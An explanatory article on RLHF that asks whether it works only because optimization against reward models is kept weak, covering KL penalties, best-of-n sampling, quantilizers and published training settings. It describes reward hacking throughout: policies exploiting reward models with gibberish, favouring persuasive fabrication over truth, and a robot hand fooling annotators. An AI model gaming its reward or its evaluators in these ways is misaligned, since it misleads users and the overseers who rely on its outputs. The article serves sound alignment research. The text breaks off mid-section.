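# Does RLHF work only because optimization against the reward model is kept weak?

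## The claim, and the training method it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any response a single score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. It released ChatGPT later that year. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it between fine-tuning on instructions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a unit test checks the answer.

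Reward models have faults, and a language model trained hard enough for a high score tends to exploit those faults. Researchers have known this since the early experiments, yet RLHF produces assistants that people like to use. One explanation is that developers never optimize very hard against the reward model. They penalize drift from the starting model, stop training early, or pick the best of a few samples, so the output stays close to text that people already found acceptable. If that is the whole explanation, the success of RLHF is weak evidence that anyone has put human values into a reward model.

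### How RLHF works

InstructGPT is the standard example of RLHF. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts and rank model outputs. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the written responses, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting reference model is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline for measuring drift.

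For the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an economical way to gather judgements. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Its training rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

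P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

When two responses have equal scores, a labeler should be equally likely to prefer either one. If the first scores one point higher, a labeler should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the human demonstrations.

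Reward models in the InstructGPT project picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labelers whose choices they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. So the reward models predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have, at least on the sort of responses that both had seen.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. It receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The 31,000 prompts for this step came with no human labels at all, so nobody is on hand to object when the reward model gives a bad response a high score. What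 training maximizes is the average, over prompts and responses, of

r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The first term is the proxy score. The second penalizes the policy for making a response more probable than it was at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added it "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". In their main version they also mixed in some pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered results on several standard language benchmarks.

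Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These comparisons measure the combined effect of RLHF and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time.

### KL divergence by example

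KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model writes a good answer 30% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time, and that training shifts the policy to 75% and 25%. For each answer, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the two logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

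0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.70) ≈ 0.69 − 0.26 = 0.43

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. A policy that has not moved sits at zero. One that always gives the good answer sits at ln(1 / 0.30), or 1.2 nats. Rare responses cost far more: if the policy always wrote something that the reference model writes once in a million tries, the divergence would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. (People speak loosely of "KL distance", but swapping the two distributions changes the figure, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.)

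Suppose the reward model gives the good answer 1 point and the poor one 0, and β is 0.5. A policy that does not change gets 0.30 after the penalty. One that always gives the good answer gets 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The policy that gives it 75% of the time gets 0.75 − 0.21 = 0.54, which beats both. The penalty therefore keeps the policy below the highest proxy score even when the reward model is right, as it is here, and the policy still gives the poor answer 25% of the time.

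### Proxy score and true score

The benefit of weak optimization comes from the gap between the score that training optimizes and the quality people want. Researchers call that quality the true score and measure it with fresh human judges or, in synthetic experiments, with a larger reward model in place of humans. The general warning about such gaps is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

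Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy's proxy score improves even on new prompts, while its true score falls. Training on more prompts would not help, because the proxy score is a flawed measure. Lambert calls the problem "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is itself a learned model.

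The reward model can mispredict what labelers would say, and labelers can approve of things that are not good. The phrase "human values" tends to obscure the second problem. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and no broader notion of human values. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the annotators' viewpoint and the object. Even a reward model that predicted those annotators perfectly would have rewarded this, because they saw only flat images, in which it looked the same as reaching for the object.

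### Who makes the claim

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the case most bluntly in an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*. The post compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players by training on an indisputable reward, winning the game. Karpathy asks what would have happened had DeepMind used RLHF instead. People would look at pairs of board positions and say which they liked better. A network would learn from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons to imitate this "vibe check", and the program would then learn to reach positions that the network scored highly. Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. People may like positions that don't lead to a win. Worse, the optimizer would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the training data, that happen to get very high scores.

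Karpathy thinks that language models have both problems, and says he is somewhat surprised that RLHF works for them at all. He warns that "you can't even run RLHF for too long" because the policy learns to game the reward model. It may start answering many prompts with the word "the" over and over, and the reward model will rate this as excellent. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but others turn up the next time, so they run "a few hundred/thousand steps" and stop. The post is a practitioner's account and gives no measurements. Karpathy still considers RLHF a net benefit, which people who cite the post tend to leave out. His main reason is that judging is easier than writing: most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several. This suggests that the comparisons carry information that the demonstrations lack.

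Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI had made a more general argument a year earlier in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones that a network gets wrong. Gleave knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Even very capable systems were vulnerable. Gleave's team had trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The training step in RLHF is not meant to attack the reward model, but it searches for high scores and reinforces a mistaken one as much as a deserved one. Gleave points out that reward models for language gave high scores to gibberish even after repeated rounds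 of new human data, "necessitating KL regularization during training".

On this account, RLHF starts with a policy that imitates people, which is fairly safe, and the developers "choose how much additional optimization pressure to exert". In discussion of the essay, Gleave went further, saying that the main reason RLHF might work without a robust reward model was that the KL penalty might be enough. Gleave also did not expect robust models soon. The essay gives openly subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy and society, and a 35% chance that they never do. The Go result is an analogy, since a Go program is not a reward model, and the gibberish is more direct evidence.

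*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a narrower point when it calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far the policy can move, which limits the damage a faulty proxy can do, but it does not correct the proxy.

### Three claims in one

"RLHF works only because optimization is weak" combines at least three claims, and people often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for all.

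- (a) The optimization pressure that developers apply in practice is small.
- (b) More pressure on the same reward model makes the results worse.
- (c) The good behaviour of the trained model comes mostly from the reference model, and not from an accurate model of human values.

Claim (a) is about how developers behave. One can check it by looking at the KL divergence of finished models, the number of training steps, or the number of samples from which a developer picks the best, though none of these measures pressure perfectly. Whether the pressure is "small" also depends on what it is compared with. A policy may have moved far from its reference model and still be well short of the point where the true score starts to fall.

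Claim (b) can be tested by freezing a reward model, optimizing against it increasingly hard, and having a separate judge score the results. In experiments of this kind, the true score typically rises and then falls, so the claim should include the words "beyond some point". If that point comes almost immediately, RLHF can barely improve the model, whereas if it comes late, (b) is true but not very interesting.

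Claim (c) is about what deserves credit for RLHF's success, and it is the claim that bears on human values. Testing it requires comparing the trained policy with its own reference model, or swapping in a better or worse reward model and seeing what changes. Karpathy asserts (a) and (b), but his remark about poems is hard to reconcile with (c). Gleave's description of RLHF as an imitative policy plus a chosen amount of optimization pressure comes closer to all three claims.

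### The engineering reading

The same facts support a less alarming account, in which the reward model only has to be right about the responses that the policy writes, because training never applies it to anything else. The method's designers understood the KL penalty this way from the beginning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote that it keeps the policy near "the range where r is valid". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still explains the penalty in nearly the same terms.

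On this reading, limited optimization is no more a sign of failure than a kitchen scale's maximum load. A scale that reads correctly up to five kilograms works as intended, and cooks who need to weigh more can get one with a wider range. In RLHF, the equivalent is collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model, which Ziegler and colleagues already did 19 times during a run. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued for this view to Gleave in 2023.

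Both sides can accept (a) and (b), but they disagree about what it takes to widen the range. Karpathy expects each batch of corrections to leave other faults for the optimizer to find, and Gleave worries that the policy will find them faster than people can supply corrections. On the engineering reading, each round of labels allows a bit more optimization, and that is enough. Who is right depends on how many labels a given amount of further optimization takes, which can't be settled from first principles. The robot hand shows a weakness in the engineering reading, because if people approve of the wrong thing, they will probably approve of it again when asked about the latest outputs.

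### What "only" adds

Without the word "only", the claim is that RLHF needs limits on optimization against the reward model, and (b) is enough to establish that. The word "only" adds the claim that the reward model itself contributes little to RLHF's success, which requires (c). The two claims are easy to confuse because a reward model that fails under strong optimization can seem never to have held much useful information.

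The earlier example, with one addition, shows why this does not follow. The good answer still scores 1 and the poor one 0, but the reward model also mistakenly gives a 5 to a piece of gibberish that the reference model produces once in a million tries. With β at 0.5, the policy that maximizes the training objective gives the good answer about 75% of the time, up from 30%, and produces gibberish less than 1% of the time. With β at 0.1, it produces almost nothing but gibberish. So (b) holds, but (c) fails, because the whole rise from 30% to 75% came from the reward model correctly scoring the good answer above the poor one.

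The verdict on (c) flips if one number changes, so that the reward model scores the good and the poor answer equally. Mild optimization then leaves the policy giving good answers about 30% of the time, as before, and whatever merit it has comes from the reference model. Under heavy optimization, both this case and the original one end in gibberish. They differ only in how far the true score rises above the reference model's before it falls. InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% over the model trained only on demonstrations looks more like the original case, if one accepts the labelers' preferences as the true score.

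## How the KL penalty, best-of-n sampling and early stopping limit a policy

In the last example, the policy gave mostly good answers when β was 0.5 and almost nothing but gibberish when β was 0.1. Both results follow from an exact formula for the policy that maximizes the penalized score. Similar formulas exist for best-of-n sampling and for an idealized version of early stopping.

### The KL penalty

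For a given prompt x, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

To compute it, take the reference model's probability for each response and multiply it by e raised to the power of the score divided by β. Then divide by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving the formula for the score gives r = β · ln(π*/π₀) + β · ln Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

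β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

where KL(π ‖ π*) is the KL divergence of the policy from π*. Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

In the example with β at 0.5, the good answer has a weight of 0.30 × e² = 2.22, the poor one 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, and the gibberish 0.000001 × e¹⁰ = 0.022. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 75%, 24% and 0.7%. Because the score is in an exponent, the policy changes abruptly from good to useless as β falls. Gibberish makes up 6% of the output at β = 0.4 and 97% at β = 0.25.

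Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of a Bayesian update, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a factor for how well it fits the evidence, then rescales. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the result. On this reading, a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. The 73% preference for a response that scores one point higher amounts to odds of 2.7 to 1. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of that response relative to the lower-scoring one by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a mild preference counts as near-certain proof.

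Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would be undesirable even with a perfect reward model, since a language model should be able to write more than one thing. They conclude that RLHF seems to work because it minimizes a KL divergence, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence but isn't reinforcement learning, does about as well as RLHF.

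This argument differs from claim (c), that most of the improvement comes from the reference model, because the distribution that the policy approaches, π*, incorporates the reward model's scores. The argument is about which description of the algorithm is correct, and it does not establish how much of the improvement comes from the reward model.

The formula also limits how much more likely any response can become. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.5 the limit is a factor of 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. At β = 0.05 it is 485 million, which offers very little protection.

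An ordinary reward model can output any number, so it has no such ceiling. If the scores for a prompt span R points, the factor is exp(R/β). The gibberish in the example scored 5 points, which at β = 0.5 allows a factor of about 22,000 and a probability of up to 2.2%. Developers can restore a fixed ceiling by clipping the scores, which means treating any score above a chosen value as equal to that value.

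### Early stopping

Without a KL penalty, the length of the training run has to limit the policy. In an idealized version of training, each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η · r), where η is a small step size, and then rescales. After t steps, the policy is the reference distribution times exp(ηt · r), rescaled. This is the same formula as for the KL penalty, with β = 1/(ηt).

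With η at 0.01, stopping after 200 steps gives the same policy as β = 0.5. The policy produces gibberish 6% of the time at step 250 and 97% of the time at step 400. A developer who stopped at step 200 would see a clear improvement and no sign of the collapse that follows. An unpenalized run continues until the policy collapses unless somebody keeps checking the true score and decides when to stop. A penalized run can in principle continue until it settles at π*.

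Actual training differs from the formula in two ways. First, it learns from sampled responses, so it cannot reinforce one that is never sampled. A run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of drawing a particular one-in-a-million response from the reference model, which makes a short run safer than the formula suggests. But all responses also share the same network weights, so reinforcing one makes similar ones more likely, and the policy can reach strange text through a series of slightly less strange steps. Early stopping is therefore only approximately equivalent to the KL penalty in theory, though OpenAI's experiments with a synthetic judge found that the two had much the same effect.

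### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. A developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so its chance of selection is at most n times its probability in a single draw, however high its score. For example, a harmful response with a base probability of one in a million has at most a 16 in a million chance of being selected at n = 16. The same limit applies to the total probability of any group of responses, including all harmful ones.

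*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given response y. If no two responses tie, this probability is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. At n = 16, a rare response at the very top of the ranking becomes almost 16 times as likely as in a single draw, while a rare one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

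Researchers usually report the KL divergence of best-of-n as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each response with its percentile u in the ranking of scores. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the distribution of the highest draw gives the formula. For n = 16, it comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

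The derivation assumes that the percentiles are continuous, which in practice means the n draws hardly ever contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest case is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the reward model prefers 1. At most, the best-of-n policy always outputs 1, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long, varied responses but less accurate for prompts with few plausible answers. For "What is the capital of France?", it was already well off at n of around 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula tend to overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the reference model.

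They also show that best-of-n can beat a single draw from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time when the reward model is the judge. This is because n + 1 draws from the same model are equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n. The table lists this figure with the other two.

| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million response | Highest possible win rate, judged by the reward model |
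|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4 in a million | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16 in a million | 94% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 64 in a million | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6% | 99.998% |

Most of the possible gain in win rate comes from the first few draws, while exposure to rare responses keeps growing in proportion to n. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, which is why Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in 2022 that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization. In settings such as summarization, they could typically take reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true score started to fall, and matching that with best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per response. But a small amount of optimization can be enough. In WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, best-of-64 did better than the model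 trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites.

They also warned that "not all nats are equal", as the one-in-a-million response illustrates. Best-of-16 produces it at most 16 times in a million, while another policy with the same KL divergence, 1.8 nats, could produce it about one time in six. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use all the KL divergence it is allowed to make one rare response common. Whether a trained policy does so depends on how much the reward model overrates that response.

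### Quantilizers

The best-of-n ceiling holds even if no one knows which responses are harmful. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a general theory around this property in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, by how useful they seem. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The main guarantee, as given in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), is that the expected harm is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

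A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so if costs are never negative, it grows by at most a factor of 1/q. This keeps expected cost low without anyone having to specify the costs, provided that the base distribution rarely incurs them.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better by the stated measure of usefulness. If no action may become more than ten times as likely, the best strategy raises the top-ranked actions to ten times their base probability, working down the list until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the quantilizer with q = 0.1. The wiki article *Mild optimization* describes the same idea as a game against an adversary who can make any improbable outcome terrible. Aiming for a single outcome would give the adversary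 an obvious target, so the quantilizer spreads its probability over many outcomes.

Best-of-n has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but its cutoff is less sharp. In best-of-16, all 16 draws fall outside the top sixteenth of the distribution about 36% of the time. The two methods are still similar enough for Taylor's result to explain why picking the best of a few samples is a fairly safe way to use a faulty reward model.

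The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it does little against flaws that the reference model shows often. Suppose the reference model states a confident falsehood in 5% of its responses and the reward model favors confident answers. Best-of-16 could then return a confident falsehood 56% of the time, which is the chance that at least one turns up in 16 draws. Rare harms also add up with use. A rate of 16 in a million produces 16,000 harmful responses per billion, which may be tolerable for rudeness but not for instructions for making a weapon.

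Long sequences of actions are a second difficulty. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and the reference model would take each of them 6% of the time, independently. It would complete the plan less than once in a trillion tries. If a developer samples 16 candidates at every step, and the reward model always scores the harmful one highest when it appears, the plan succeeds about 1% of the time. Sampling can make each step at most 16 times as likely, but it can make the whole sequence up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. Choosing among 16 complete sequences would keep the ceiling at 16 but improve performance on a long task much less. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extended the method to sequences of decisions, but only by assuming that harms at different stages are independent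 of one another. A plan whose steps are harmful only in combination violates that assumption.

The reference model may also be unsafe, even if it learned from safe people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies an idealized Bayesian imitator, which spreads its belief over everything the demonstrator might do. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give non-negligible probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. By a standard rule of thumb, someone who has watched 1,000 demonstrations without seeing an action should still give it a probability of about one in a thousand. Best-of-16 sampling could raise that to 1.6%. The paper finds that when the base policy is such an imitator, a KL limit must be fairly tight to keep a reinforcement learner from getting near-maximal reward, and that more demonstrations relax the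 limit only extremely slowly. Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the result does not estimate the risk in current systems, but it is a reason to doubt that staying close to a model of human behaviour guarantees safety.

Best-of-16 sampling can make any response, good or bad, at most 16 times more likely. If the reference model writes a brilliant proof once in a million tries, best-of-16 will find it at most 16 times in a million. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey (2019) argues that quantilization suits tasks where doing moderately better than the demonstrations is enough, and where everything important is reflected in either the stated goal or people's own behaviour. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation preserves any guarantee. If losses are limited but possible gains are not, choosing the top-scoring action may be better. Much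 of what people ask of a chat assistant plausibly meets Carey's conditions, but it is less clear that open-ended autonomous work does.

### Whether reinforcement learning breaks correlations that filtering keeps

Best-of-n is a form of filtering, which means that it only selects among things the reference model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the model. Whether this makes it more dangerous was the subject of a long exchange on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. It began when Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, wrote that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting or filtering as a way of getting useful work out of a model. (Buck is the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.)

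A commenter called davidad objected that human judges make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication that looks well reasoned to "I don't know". Ordinary text that looks well reasoned is somewhat more likely to be consistent and correct, and a model that imitates text inherits this correlation. Filtering for responses that look well reasoned should therefore also select for correct ones. Davidad argued that reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for looking right by any available means, which tends to weaken the correlation.

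Buck replied with the exponential formula. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the score, so two responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. If 80% of the reference model's responses at some score are true, then so are 80% of the trained policy's responses at that score. Filtering has the same property. The methods differ in how much weight they put on each score, and Buck argued that one would need to know how scores relate to true quality before saying which does more harm.

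That answers the argument as davidad first put it, but there is an important exception. LawrenceC, another commenter, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one bad sentence that scores 100,000 by mistake. Filtering for scores above 99 leaves about 10,000 sentences, so the bad one comes up one time in 10,000. With a KL penalty, keeping the bad sentence's probability below 1% requires a β of about 11,000. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence is less than 1% more likely than the worst, so training has almost no useful effect. The results differ because exponential reweighting depends heavily on how high a score is, and a filter only checks whether it passes the threshold. Clipping the scores would remove this difference. How much the difference matters in practice depends on whether the tails of reward models' error distributions include errors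 this extreme.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then built a case in which reinforcement learning does break the correlation. Their imaginary model has three submodules. A produces content that is both true and persuasive, B content that is true but adds nothing to persuasiveness, and C content that is persuasive but adds nothing to truth. If a, b and c are the submodules' random outputs, and the weights w_A, w_B and w_C add up to 1, then

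truth = w_A · a + w_B · b
persuasiveness = w_A · a + w_C · c

The judges can measure only persuasiveness. Since a appears in both lines, persuasiveness and truth are correlated, so selecting persuasive outputs raises average truth. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights, putting all the weight on whichever of A and C is more persuasive on average.

Suppose the weights start out equal, A and B average 1, C averages 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Outputs then average 1.0 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. About one output in 60 reaches a persuasiveness of 2 or more, and outputs at exactly 2 average 1.17 for truth. Reinforcement learning also raises persuasiveness to 2, but it does so by putting all the weight on C, which reduces truth to zero. If the averages of A and C are swapped, filtering for a persuasiveness of 2 gives an average truth of 1.5, while reinforcement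 learning puts all the weight on A and gives an average truth of 2. The result depends on whether honest or empty persuasion is the easier way to a high score, so the model does not show that reinforcement learning is worse in general.

Marks explained that the toy model's apparent contradiction of Buck's formula arises because the model can only mix three fixed submodules, so it cannot represent the reweighted distribution. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, made the same point and added that, with a KL penalty, the mismatch can only come from such a limit on what the model can represent. Marks thought real networks might well have similar limits, because the reweighted distribution could be strange for a network to learn. But Marks doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people had seen in RLHF, since overoptimization also occurs with best-of-n, where the toy model predicts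 no problem.

Some later evidence suggests that trained policies fall short of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models Is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz et al., 2023) found, in controlled experiments on synthetic and natural language tasks, that policies were more likely to rely on features that were easy to extract from the model after pretraining. If sounding right is easier for a model than being right, this favours C over A. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026), which concerns training on reasoning problems, argues that reinforcement learning concentrates on some high-probability parts of its target distribution and neglects others, so models lose diversity. It proposes training towards a filtered distribution that drops wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Neither paper shows that truth and persuasiveness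 diverge in RLHF, but both make it harder to assume that training reaches π*.

Erik Jenner came to agree with davidad that reinforcement learning might be worse than filtering, then became less sure. Jenner suggested a simpler reason why filtering seems safe: people almost never filter hard enough to match what a fine-tuned model achieves. Very strong filtering selects extreme outputs, and the correlation may not hold among those. Rohin Shah expected this problem to affect filtering more than reinforcement learning, because filtering can raise the score only by finding more and more extreme samples. LawrenceC pointed out that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences more than 30 nats from the base model. Best-of-n would need about ten trillion samples to go that far, and LawrenceC was not convinced that the result would be any safer.

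## How far preference-trained models move from their starting point

Claim (a) is that developers put little optimization pressure on their reward models. Some publish the numbers needed to check this: the KL weight β, the length of training, and sometimes how far the policy moved. The five best-documented projects date from 2019 to 2023. Three come from OpenAI: the first experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the summarization models of Stiennon and colleagues, and InstructGPT. The other two are an Anthropic chat assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and Meta's family of chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023).

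### Published settings from 2019 to 2023

These figures are historical, and current assistants go through other kinds of training too. Response lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The last column is the number of responses the policy wrote for the reward model to score.

| Project | KL weight β | KL divergence (nats) | Longest response (tokens) | Responses sampled |
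|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, story continuations | varied to hit a target | 6 and 10 (targets) | 24 | 2 million |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.03 and 0.1 | — | 75 | 2 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 0.05 | 14 and 18 | 48 | 1 million |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 0.02 | — | 1,000 | 256,000 |
| Bai and colleagues, chat assistant | 0.001 | typically under 100 | 128 | at least 200,000 in some runs |
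| *Llama 2*, chat models | 0.005 and 0.01 | — | — | 100,000 to 200,000 |

The reinforcement learning runs were short. With 512 responses in a batch, InstructGPT was trained for 500 batches and the Llama 2 models for between 200 and 400, which fits Karpathy's account. Each batch took about 330 seconds for the largest Llama 2 model, so its run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. Meta decided when to stop by evaluating the models on held-out prompts. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training for the smallest InstructGPT model and found no benefit. Its scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

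The KL weights are harder to interpret. β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so its size means little unless the reward scale is known. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a variance of 1, and Meta rescaled its scores too. Stiennon, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues all used scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a response that scores one point higher than another should have a 73% chance of being preferred, so their weights are roughly comparable.

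On that scale, the penalty mattered in the summarization project but barely mattered at Anthropic. The smaller summarization model moved 18 nats, and at 0.05 points per nat the penalty subtracted 0.9 points from its reward. That equals the gap between two summaries when people should prefer the higher-scoring one 71% of the time. At Anthropic's rate of 0.001 points per nat, a policy that moves 100 nats loses only 0.1 points, a gap at which people should prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues wrote that their penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

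When InstructGPT's developers varied the KL penalty coefficient β and had people rate the results, however, both 0 and 2 gave poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The two teams differed in their starting models, response lengths and learning rates, any of which could explain the disagreement. The Anthropic result still shows that a working assistant does not require a strong KL penalty.

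Later projects in the table generally used a smaller KL penalty coefficient (β) but also sampled fewer responses. This is reasonable if early stopping can substitute for the KL penalty, as it can in the idealized formula. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a framework for testing RLHF methods with simulated human feedback, notes that a suitable β depends on the stopping rule and the scale of the rewards. Its developers chose 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback, and performance typically peaked very early in their runs of 390 steps. A low β is therefore poor evidence that a developer let the policy move far from its starting point.

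Even with a fixed reward model, the KL coefficient β does not determine how far a policy moves from its starting model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it by up to 2% when it was too close. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting model against the same earlier reward model. The final KL divergence was 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold.

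### Newer recipes, and DeepSeek's limit on unreliable rewards

More recent recipes vary just as much. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) starts with β at 0.5, sets a target of 3 nats and trains for 170 to 180 steps of four prompts each, or about 700 prompts in total. It also freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones, which restricts the policy further. It is an example of recent settings rather than of RLHF proper, because its reward is not a model of human preferences.

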